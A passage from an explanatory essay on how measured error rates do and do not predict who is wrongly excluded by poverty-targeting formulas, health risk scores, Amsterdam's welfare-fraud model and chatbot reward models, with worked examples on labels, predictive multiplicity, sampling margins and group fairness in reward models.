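A bill of 501 to 850 shillings implies a monthly income of about 18,200 to 30,900, but these figures show only what people owe, not how many households in that band earn that much. Predictions that shrink towards the average would also put most households in a narrow range of bills. A community health volunteer in Nairobi told Africa Uncensored that most of the people she registers owe 650 shillings, which is 10 percent of income for a household that earns 6,500. The old flat fee was 500 shillings a month, so about 55 percent of informal households now face a higher charge, although joining used to be voluntary for them.

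Far more people have registered with SHA than pay into it. President William Ruto told parliament in November 2026 that it had 33.7 million registered members, and officials have described similar totals as people "covered". allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) compares such claims with SHA's own report for March, which listed 30.1 million registered people but only 4.8 million active contributors. Those registered included 12.6 million principal members from the informal sector and 4.2 million from the formal sector, and most of the rest were dependants. Employers deduct formal members' contributions from their salaries. If all the formal members were active, only about 0.6 million informal members were, or roughly 5 percent of them. If some formal members had lapsed, that percentage was higher, but it could not have exceeded 38 percent even if all of them had.

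Overcharging probably explains part of this gap, but the totals cannot show how much. Few informal workers paid under the old flat fee either, and some people may wait until they are ill to start paying. A separate fund covers basic care at local clinics, which also gives people less reason to contribute.

Some people are still left out when the charge is removed. Maritim, Mbau and colleagues, in *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, studied a Kenyan programme that gave poor households health cover. Community health workers had too few resources to find everyone, and biometric registration ran late. Some families did not know they had cover, and some had never registered their dependants.

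## Whether measured error rates predict who is excluded

The journalists who rebuilt Kenya's formula found that it missed more than half of the poorest quarter of households in a 2021 survey. Few of the families who now receive bills took part in that survey, so the finding matters to them only if it predicts the formula's errors outside the survey.

An agency knows whom its formula rejects, because it has every applicant's score, but not which of those people are poor. It can use the error rate in a test sample to estimate how many poor people the formula will exclude. If the formula misses 55 percent of the poor people sampled from group Y, and Y has 10,000 poor members, the agency can expect it to exclude about 5,500 of them. This forecast can be wrong if the label measures the wrong thing, the agency tested a different formula from the one it uses, the sample includes too few people from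 the group, or people and circumstances change after the test.

### Accurate on cost, wrong about health

The best evidence on labels comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial risk score that health systems use to select patients with complex needs for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. The industry estimates that such scores cover about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital for 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th for enrolment.

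The score was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The researchers had insurance claims and medical records, so they could test the score against both spending and health.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spending in the next year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
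| Spending in the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated for spending, so an audit comparing it with actual spending would have found almost nothing wrong. Yet Black patients at the threshold had 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Among patients with the same number of conditions, spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some Black patients had more trouble getting to a doctor, or less reason to trust one. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate the needs of people who receive less care for the same conditions.

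The score selected too few Black patients given how sick they were, but an auditor comparing selection rates could have concluded that it favoured them. Black patients made up 12 percent of the yearly records but 17.7 percent of those above the automatic threshold, so about 4.5 percent of their records qualified, compared with 2.8 percent for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that share in two ways. They replaced the healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, which raised the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This exercise used each patient's actual health, which is not available in advance, so it measures the size of the gap but does not predict what a better model would achieve. They then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made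 up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total spending, 21.0 percent when it was spending on emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The overall performance of these models varied much less. The 3 percent of patients ranked highest-risk by the spending model accounted for 16.5 percent of all spending and 10.5 percent of chronic conditions. Under the chronic-conditions model, the shares were 12.1 and 14.8 percent. A developer who looked only at these figures could have defended any of the labels.

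Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9 percent would have been Black. Changing the label reduced the bias more. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758.

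The chronic-conditions label counts only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, so it probably understates Black patients' needs too if they see doctors less often. Laboratory results support the main finding, since Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

### Labels for poverty

Togo's phone model had a similar problem, but nobody could check its predictions against a better measure. Aiken and colleagues used PMT scores both to train and to test the rural model, and the PMT explained only about 48 percent of the variation in consumption. The measured exclusion error of 53 percent is therefore the share of people with low PMT scores whom the model missed.

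A rough calculation puts the model's exclusion error against consumption at about 59 percent, compared with 71 percent for a lottery. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the PMT scores, which had a correlation of about 0.69 (the square root of 0.48) with consumption. If the phone records contain no information about consumption beyond what the PMT captures, the model's correlation with consumption is 0.41 × 0.69, or about 0.28. The 59 percent estimate follows from that correlation, assuming normally distributed values and a quota of 29 percent. The same method applied to the correlation of 0.41 gives an error against the PMT of 53 percent, which matches the measured figure. The true error against consumption could be lower than 59 percent if phone use reflects spending that the PMT overlooks, or higher because a PMT usually explains less of the variation among rural households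 than across a whole country.

The label used in an audit also affects which groups seem to be wrongly excluded. A PMT would classify the elderly Zambian couple in the brick house as fairly well off. If a phone model rejected a couple like them, an audit against PMT scores would count the rejection as correct. Such an audit can find only the errors that the phone model adds, not those the model learned from the PMT.

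Surveys tend to overstate the consumption of poor households and understate that of rich ones. Gazeaud measured how such errors affect PMTs, using a survey experiment in Tanzania that had randomly assigned one of eight consumption questionnaires to each of more than 4,000 households. He compared a PMT based on the most reliable questionnaire with PMTs based on the others. With a fixed poverty line of $1.25 a day, the less reliable data made targeting errors 10 to 34 percent more common. When the aim was to find the poorest 30 percent, the effect was small and could have been due to chance.

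Like shrinkage, misreporting that pulls every household towards the average has little effect on who fills a quota, provided that all groups misreport in the same way. Suppose a short questionnaire leads farmers to forget a tenth of what they consume, because they grow much of it themselves, while people in town remember what they bought. The formula would then predict too little consumption for households with signs of farming, and farmers would gain places at the expense of equally poor people in town. A test on data from the same questionnaire would not reveal this error.

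### Equally accurate formulas that miss different people

Two formulas with the same error rate may reject different people. In an example with 100 households, 25 of each type in the table, the poor are the rural households without land to farm and the town households that still farm because they have no paid work. Both formulas give one point for living in town and one for farming. Formula 1 selects households with two points, and Formula 2 selects those with none.

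| Household type | Poor? | Formula 1 | Formula 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, does not farm | Yes | Rejects | Selects |
| Rural, farms | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| Town, farms | Yes | Selects | Rejects |
| Town, does not farm | No | Rejects | Rejects |

Both formulas select 25 households and classify 75 correctly, with an exclusion error of 50 percent and an inclusion error of zero. No overall measure distinguishes them, but Formula 1 misses every poor household in the countryside and Formula 2 misses every poor household in town.

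The example adapts one from *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019). Predictive multiplicity means that several models perform about equally well but give conflicting predictions for some people. Marx and colleagues measure it in two ways. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developer switched to a single competing model. When they measured both for models that predict rearrest, using the COMPAS data, a model only 1 percent less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for 17 percent of people, and 44 percent received a different prediction from at least one competing model.

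They also proved a limit:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the best model) + ε

Here the error rate is the share of all people whom the model misclassifies, and ε is the extra error a competing model may have. When two models make conflicting yes-or-no predictions about a person, one of them must be wrong, so they cannot disagree on more people than their combined number of errors.

Error rates strictly limit how much two accurate models can disagree, but they hardly limit disagreement between two typical PMTs. With a quota of 20 percent, the PMTs that Brown and colleagues simulated in Africa missed 51 percent of the poor. In every 100 people, that is about 10 poor people missed and 10 others wrongly selected, or 20 errors. Two formulas with this record could disagree about as many as 40 people in 100, in which case they would have no recipients in common. Formulas fitted to the same survey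 overlap far more than that, but the error rate doesn't guarantee it. In Kidd and Wylde's simulations, the choice of method for filling gaps in the Sri Lankan data changed the result for up to 20 percent of households.

When models of similar accuracy make conflicting predictions, a developer can look for the one that is fairest to a neglected group and lose little or no accuracy. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which draws on a 2022 paper by Black, Raghavan and Barocas, distinguishes this kind of multiplicity from procedural multiplicity, in which equally accurate models have different internal workings. Models that differ only in this way make the same predictions, so they exclude the same people.

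Jain and Creel (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, doubt that this search will always help. In a case study of health care, they found that equally good models did not reflect the full range of equally useful ways to allocate places. One reason they give is that every good model may rate some qualified people as bad risks. In poverty targeting, almost any formula based on assets would reject a destitute family in a solid house. Other poor families lose their places only because an analyst happened to choose one formula over another that was just as accurate. Before anyone has settled on a formula, an audit can predict only the first kind of exclusion.

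Error rates should come from the formula in use, because a different formula could be as accurate and still misclassify different people. The formula that the Kenyan journalists rebuilt and the model in Togo's audit by group were not the ones in use.

### Too few poor people in the sample

Exclusion error is a share of poor people only, so the margin of error depends on how many *poor* members of a group the survey reached. For an exclusion error *p* measured on *n* poor people, the 95 percent margin is about

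1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 100 poor people and a measured error rate of 50 percent, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 60 percent. The last column of the table assumes that the group makes up 5 percent of households and that a fifth of its households are poor.

| Poor members sampled | Margin of error (points) | Households needed in the whole survey |
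|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | ±20 | 2,500 |
| 100 | ±10 | 10,000 |
| 400 | ±5 | 40,000 |
| 1,600 | ±2.5 | 160,000 |

Even the largest of the nine African surveys, which covered 10,265 households, would give a margin of about 10 points for a group of this size. The real margins are usually wider because interviewers visit households in clusters and neighbours resemble each other.

In Togo's national simulation, estimates of exclusion error would be much less precise for a small group than for all poor households. Aiken and colleagues report an exclusion error of 50 percent for the phone model, with a standard error of 1.3 points, or a margin of about ±2.5 points. The sample contained roughly 1,200 poor households, so a group that made up 5 percent of them would have 60, and the margin for its exclusion error would be about ±13 points.

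Comparing groups is even harder. With 100 poor people from each of two groups, the gap between their exclusion error rates has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Measured rates of 55 percent in one group and 45 percent in the other would be compatible with no difference, and also with a gap of more than 20 points. In the Bangladesh test, the estimate for minority households was uncertain in this way.

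An auditor who examines many groups will also find differences that aren't real. Suppose the formula truly misses half of the poor in each of ten groups, and the auditor samples 100 poor people from each. By chance alone, the highest measured error will be about 58 percent on average, and the lowest about 42 percent. A ministry that redesigned its programme around the worst group would be responding to chance. In the next survey, that group's measured error would probably be closer to 50 percent, and another group's would be the highest.

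### Amsterdam's model in testing and in use

Error rates measured on a large sample with a good label still describe only the people tested, at the time of the test. Amsterdam's Smart Check is an unusually well-documented example of what can happen after such a test. The city built the model to decide which welfare applications investigators should examine, so the mistake at issue was a needless investigation, not the loss of a place in a program. A wrong flag still harms the applicant, because an investigator can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

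Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and leaving out sex, nationality and age. The city consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project. It also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

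Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of each test of the city's model. The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The fairness measure was the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Applicants without Dutch nationality were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than those with it, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

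The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. After retraining, the gap by nationality almost vanished. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Amsterdam listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, and cited its bias analysis.

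The model screened real applications between June and August 2023, with nearly 1,600 screened over the whole pilot. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better than they were at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The city ended the pilot that November and went back to having caseworkers screen applications.

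Nobody has established why the bias reversed. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks this mismatch set the cutoff too low, which would explain the excess of flags but doesn't obviously explain the change in who received them. The share of a group that the model wrongly flags equals the share that did nothing wrong multiplied by the model's false positive rate, which is the chance that it flags such a person.

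In the figures for the first model, about 53 percent of Dutch applicants and 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. If the reweighted model wrongly flagged equal shares of the two groups in that population, its false positive rate must have been about 30 percent higher for non-Dutch applicants. It should then have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often in the pilot, where nearly all the new applicants were blameless, but it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. Something else must have changed, such as who applied, how their characteristics related to errors, or how investigators judged cases, which the city admitted was partly subjective.

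Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied. If the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a 22 percent gap would mean about 88 women and 72 men, which chance could easily produce. If it wrongly flagged 30 percent, the gap would mean about 264 women and 216 men, which chance would be unlikely to explain.

Lighthouse Reports analysed the data and found that full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged before the pilot, and that reweighting by nationality had widened this gap. The city said it had not looked at whether applicants had children. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups with more true cases, though it can help when the labels undercount a group's cases.

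One city's pilot cannot show how often bias changes between testing and use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency using five years of real decisions, notes that there is still little evidence on how deployed public systems behave.

### Targeting errors and poverty in Chinese cities

*How Relevant Is Targeting to the Success of an Antipoverty Program?* (Ravallion, 2009) tests whether a programme with low error rates also does more for the poor. It examines Di Bao, which Chen, Ravallion and Wang (2006), in *Di Bao*, describe as an attempt to ensure that no registered city resident in China has an income below a set level. Ravallion used a very large survey to compare the programme's targeting with its effect on poverty in different parts of the country. He concluded that the standard targeting measures were "uninformative or even deceptive" about both its effect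 on poverty and its cost-effectiveness.

Three imaginary cities show how this can happen. Each has 100 households, of which 20 are poor, and each poor household is 100 yuan below the poverty line.

| | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Households paid | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Poor households paid | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Payment (yuan) | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Exclusion error | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| Inclusion error | 0% | 40% | 0% |
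| Fall in the total shortfall | 10% | 60% | 5% |

City 2 has the highest inclusion error and by far the largest effect on poverty. City 3 has no targeting errors but reduces poverty the least, because its payments are tiny. An official who ranked the cities by inclusion error would put the most effective programme last. Ravallion (2017) argues that governments and lenders have often judged programmes this way, because inclusion errors cost the budget money while exclusion errors save it.

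Doan and Howes (2012), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Targeting and Program Performance*, reply that the weak relationship in China came from comparing places with different income distributions. Governments usually choose between programmes for the same population, and in simulations of that choice, better-targeted programmes were much more cost-effective, though the effect on poverty depended on which errors had changed. The relationship was weaker when they applied targeting results from one population to another, but some measures remained useful.

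The two findings are compatible. In City 2, moving the eight misdirected payments to poor households would eliminate the shortfall instead of cutting it by 60 percent, so fewer errors help when the place, the budget and the payment stay the same. The Di Bao result is a reason not to use error rates to compare programmes that differ in these respects. It is weaker evidence on whether a test can predict which people a given programme will miss, because the outcome Ravallion studied was the amount of poverty, not who was left out.

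### What a test can forecast

Error rates predict well how many poor people a formula will miss if the population stays much the same and the test sample is drawn from everyone who might need the money, including people without phones. If a country has a million poor people and a test gives an exclusion error of 50 percent with a margin of 2.5 percentage points, the formula will miss between about 475,000 and 525,000 of them. This forecast covers only the selection step. The same method can forecast the total for a particular group if the label is equally valid for that group and the sample includes enough of its poor members.

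Estimates of total error also stay accurate longer than lists of which households are poor. In the African simulations, a delay of one or two years raised the error under a quota by less than 10 points, whereas in Uganda nearly half of a PMT's correct choices were out of date after two years. A ministry with an old test can therefore still estimate roughly how many poor people its formula misses, even when it can no longer identify them. This estimate is much less reliable when decisions based on the model change what it scores, as happens when a developer trains a chatbot to produce answers that a reward model rates highly.

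## Errors of reward models by group

A poverty formula's mistake affects the household it scored. A reward model's mistake is harder to trace to the people it affects, because one comparison can involve several people. For example, a woman in Lagos might ask a chatbot, in Nigerian English, how her deaf father should look for work, and an annotator in Ohio might then read two answers and mark the better one. An auditor could group such comparisons by the woman's background, the annotator's background, the father's disability or the dialect of the question.

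| Group | What the auditor compares | An error the audit could find |
|---|---|---|
| People who write prompts | Scores or accuracy on the questions each group asks | The model judges answers about farming less well than answers about software |
| People whose preferences the data record | Accuracy on each group's own choices | The model usually ranks first the answers that older annotators rejected |
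| People described in the text | Scores for texts that differ only in the person described | The same career advice scores higher when the prompt mentions a man |
| Dialects and languages | Scores or accuracy on the same content in two forms | The model picks the worse answer once both are in dialect |

A model can pass one of these audits and fail another. For example, it could match the choices of deaf and hearing annotators equally well but still score good advice lower when the advice is for a deaf person.

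### One score for people who disagree

In the earlier example, 70 percent of annotators preferred answer A and 30 percent preferred B, so training put A's score log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, above B's. The model ranks A first, which matches every choice the majority made and none of the minority's. A developer would report an accuracy of 70 percent, while ranking B first would give 30 percent. The model is also perfectly calibrated, because it correctly predicts that 70 percent of choices will go to A. Training a chatbot on this score can make it answer A almost every time, even though only 70 percent of annotators preferred A.

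The same labels could come from annotators who all find the choice difficult and would each pick A seven times out of ten. In that case the score is right for everyone. Nobody can tell the two cases apart without recording who gave each label.

The problem is even harder to see in overall accuracy when the groups usually agree. If they agree on 80 percent of prompts and the model always predicts the majority's preference, its accuracy is 100 percent for the majority, 80 percent for the minority and 94 percent overall. A developer who saw only the 94 percent would have little reason to suspect that the model is wrong for the minority on every prompt where the groups disagree.

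With more than two answers, a reward model's ranking need not follow the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of annotators who would choose it over another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each answer any score, and that every pair is compared equally often.

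Suppose that 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B wins with a fitted score about 0.3 points above A's, although most annotators prefer A to B. Without C in the comparisons, A would win. A developer who decides which answers to show annotators can therefore unintentionally change which group's preferred answer wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also influence the result. If the 60 percent who prefer A pretended to like B least, A's count would stay at 60 percent, B's would fall to 40, and A would win.

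Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80 of 100 users each lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant and the other 20 each gain 20 points, mentioning it produces a net gain of 320 points, but 80 percent of the labels favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many there are. They also warn that a system that gave strong feelings full weight could serve a small group with extreme preferences.

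Their own method estimates a range of scores for each answer, which can reveal disagreement even when nobody recorded its source. They tested it on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without giving the model that information. The answers explained 89 percent of the variation in estimated scores in the helpfulness data and 77 percent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent in the combined data. A developer can infer from a low figure like this that something is missing from the data, but not which people disagree.

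### Equal rewards or equal accuracy

Researchers have defined a fair reward model in at least two incompatible ways. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) requires equal average rewards for equally good texts from different groups. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to match each group's preferences equally well.

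Two hypothetical models show how much these definitions differ. Model 1 gives 2 points to one answer in each pair and 0 to the other. The preferred answer always gets the 2 points in group X, but only half the time in group Y. Model 2 always scores the preferred answer higher in both groups, but adds 5 points to every score in group Y.

| | Average reward, X | Average reward, Y | Accuracy, X | Accuracy, Y |
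|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 1 | 6 | 100% | 100% |

Model 1 passes the test of equal average rewards, although it does no better than chance for Y. Model 2 makes no mistakes, but its average rewards are far from equal.

Whether Model 2's extra points cause harm depends on how a developer uses the scores. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that Bradley-Terry training does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares only answers to the same prompt, so the 5 points cancel out. They would matter if a developer pooled answers from many prompts and kept those scoring above 3 as training examples. The developer would then keep all of Y's answers, including the bad ones, and none of X's. Equal average reward is therefore a reasonable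 test for a model that filters data but a poor one for a model that only ranks answers to the same prompt.

Song and colleagues tested eight reward models on scientific writing by researchers in eight disciplines, including physics, economics and computer science, with 2,000 papers from each. Each prompt asked for an abstract to fit a paper's title, and the models scored the real abstract as the answer. In every model, average rewards differed between disciplines, and the difference was statistically significant for at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines. With samples this large, however, even small differences can be significant. The test also assumes that abstracts are equally good in every discipline, which nobody checked. It includes no worse answers, so it cannot detect whether a model ranks answers wrongly.

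They also concluded that the best reward models are the fairest, because the two leaders on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, had the smallest gaps between disciplines as a percentage of average reward. The gaps were 10 and 12 percent for these two models and up to 263 percent for the others. But dividing by the average reward makes little sense, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If two groups average 1 and 2, the gap is 67 percent, and adding 10 points to every score reduces it to 9 percent without changing any ranking. One model had a gap of −112 percent because its average reward was negative. A statistic that doesn't depend on the zero point, and compares differences between disciplines with differences within them, ranked one of the two leaders first and the other second to last.

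A real model can come close to Model 2. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, treat rewards as a resource to share out evenly, and their groups are mainly types of data, such as helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. An ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer in 74.4 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 73.2 percent of harmlessness comparisons, but gave much higher rewards to the helpfulness data. They then trained models with an added incentive to make the *margin*, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's, similar across comparisons. One version measures evenness with Jain's index, which for *n* margins *a* is

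(Σ*a*)² / (*n* Σ*a*²)

The index is 1 when all margins are equal. For margins of 1 and 3, it is 16/20, or 0.8. The two types of data then received more similar rewards, and average accuracy on these comparisons changed by less than half a point. It isn't obvious why this worked, since extra points for a whole type of data don't change any margin.

### Training for equal accuracy

Choi and colleagues build their definition into training. For each group, they calculate the average probability that the model gives to the answers its members chose. In the simplest version, these averages may differ between groups by no more than a set tolerance. Another version makes the comparison only among people who are alike in a permitted trait, such as age, because a tutoring chatbot may reasonably adapt to a user's age but should not adapt to sex. Training alternates between two steps:

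1. Adjust the reward model to minimize its ordinary loss plus a penalty for each gap between groups.
2. Raise the penalty on gaps that still exceed the tolerance and lower it on the others.

The method uses probabilities because a count of right and wrong rankings does not change when the model's weights change slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. It also compares every group with one reference group, which for 20 groups means 19 comparisons instead of 190. As a result, two groups that are each within the tolerance of the reference group can differ from each other by up to twice the tolerance. The guarantee on the remaining gap gets weaker as the smallest group gets smaller, for much the same reason that poverty surveys cannot measure exclusion errors precisely in small groups.

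In the 70/30 example, where the groups disagree, the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.7 and the minority's choice 0.3. A model that isn't given the user's group can be equally accurate for both groups only by giving A and B the same score, which makes both probabilities 0.5. This removes the minority's disadvantage, but the scores then don't indicate which answer is better. A model that is given the user's group could rank A first for one group and B first for the other. Choi and colleagues allow for this, taking the group from records, a classifier or a language model's prediction from the prompt. If the prediction is wrong, the user gets the answer another group prefers.

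They trained three small models on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many backgrounds rated chatbot answers, and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct reply is that nobody can tell. On these questions, Google's Gemma-2-2B had a bias score of 14.7, where zero means no lean towards stereotypes. The three versions of the method lowered it to between 6.8 and 13.0, and accuracy fell by at most about a point. The other two models improved less.

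These results are weaker evidence for the fairness constraint than they look. The BBQ comparison is with the original language models, so part of the improvement may come from training on PRISM, even without the constraint. The groups also differ, because the constraint concerns the people who gave the ratings and BBQ concerns the people described in its questions.

Defining fairness as equal accuracy also treats annotators' choices as correct. If annotators from every group tend to reward confident wrong answers, a model can predict each group's choices equally well and still fail its users. Similarly, the American hospital score predicted spending accurately but underestimated Black patients' needs.

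### Dialect

The most detailed audit of dialect concerns African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench comparisons that were not about programming, both in the original and translated into the dialect. They translated the prompts and both answers using grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked.

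Every model did worse on the translations. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, from about 78 to 74 percent, which means nearly a fifth more errors. The fall was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. When the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model ranked a refusal highest in standard English, but an answer that gave out a number ranked highest in the translation.

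The models also scored the standard-English version of an answer higher than the translated one. The average difference ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations of the paired differences, which is moderate to large. Some of the difference may be due to odd text rather than the dialect. In an earlier check of the spelling rules, students who spoke the dialect rated the translations 4.7 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.0 for sounding natural. A useful control would be standard English with an equal number of unusual spellings.

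The results were different for human-written text. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 real dialect texts, mostly tweets, along with a standard-English equivalent of each. Six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test is also limited, because tweets are unlike chatbot answers and these had no prompts. The two tests together are fairly good evidence that reward models judge less accurately when a conversation has been translated into dialect, but they don't show whether the models penalize the dialect as people actually write it.

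When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models still scored standard-English answers higher. Whether this is an error depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy if it used the dialect than if it used standard English. The fall in accuracy is more worrying, because a reward model that ranked the worse answer first would serve these users badly whichever dialect the answers were in.

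### Whose opinions the scores match

On some questions people favour different answers, and none is better. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every answer option for 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned the scores into percentages with the same exponential formula that Bradley-Terry uses and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of respondents. The comparison gives an alignment score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model's percentages equal the group's. A second test used PRISM.

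On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, and it depended more on the model than on the group. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly on the survey questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Their rankings agreed most for income groups (0.91) and only weakly for ethnic groups (0.30), so these results don't support a claim that all reward models favour the same ethnic groups.

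Part of the shared order may come from the measure. If a model scores all the options about the same, its percentages are nearly equal. On a question with two options, such a model has an alignment of 1.0 with a group that splits 50 to 50, and 0.6 with a group that splits 90 to 10 in either direction. Groups whose members disagree would then seem better represented than groups with firm shared views. The low ranks of some religious groups and of people with more extreme political views fit this explanation.

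Elle also told the models whom to represent, with additions to the prompt such as "I was born as a female." This hardly changed the scores, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the added description. A developer who knows a user's group therefore can't assume that an existing reward model will use this information well. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond better.

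The values a reward model favors come partly from the annotators' data and partly from the language model it is built on. Developers usually build a reward model by retraining a language model already trained on a huge collection of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma and finds systematic differences in the values they reward. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data. Recruiting a more representative panel of annotators may therefore correct only part of the imbalance.

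### People described in the text

In this kind of audit, a researcher changes the person in a text or picture, keeps everything else the same and compares the scores. Demir and colleagues, working at Meta, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. For the pairs where this should make no difference to the answer, they had a language model write 16 answers per prompt. They then used Skywork, an open reward model, to score the same answers under both prompts. Skywork gave higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person.

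Skywork's bonus was larger for answers that the language model had originally written for the white or male version of the prompt. A bonus that was the same for every answer to a prompt would cancel in training, like Model 2's 5 points, but an unequal bonus can make the reward model rank the same two answers differently depending on whom the prompt describes. Training can then teach a chatbot to treat those people differently.

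Image generators use reward models too. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used these models to score sets of pictures that varied in race and gender but little else. Two popular reward models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked pictures of white people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". Another, VQAScore, ranked white people first for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones. The pictures in a set sometimes also differed in details such as earrings or background, but the pattern appeared in several datasets.

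When a prompt named an occupation, the scores tended to favour the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States. The effect was strongest for plain portraits and weaker when the picture also showed a uniform or a workplace. Shrinkage in poverty formulas is similarly strongest when the features give little information about the household. Shrinkage does not fully explain the scores, because the models also scored men higher in many occupations where most workers are women, while the reverse did not happen.

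Tests involving disability and stereotypes have been less thorough. All seven of Elle's models did worse on BBQ questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women. When Ouyang and colleagues scored pairs of sentences that differed in how stereotypical they were, their ordinary reward model tended to score the more stereotypical one higher. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports a test in which ten open models scored every possible one-token (roughly, one-word) reply to questions about values. Some showed biases about particular identity groups, perhaps as a side effect of training against harmful answers. If annotators often rejected insults aimed at a group, the model might learn to give low scores to the group's name as well as to the insult.

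### What a score implies for a chatbot's answers

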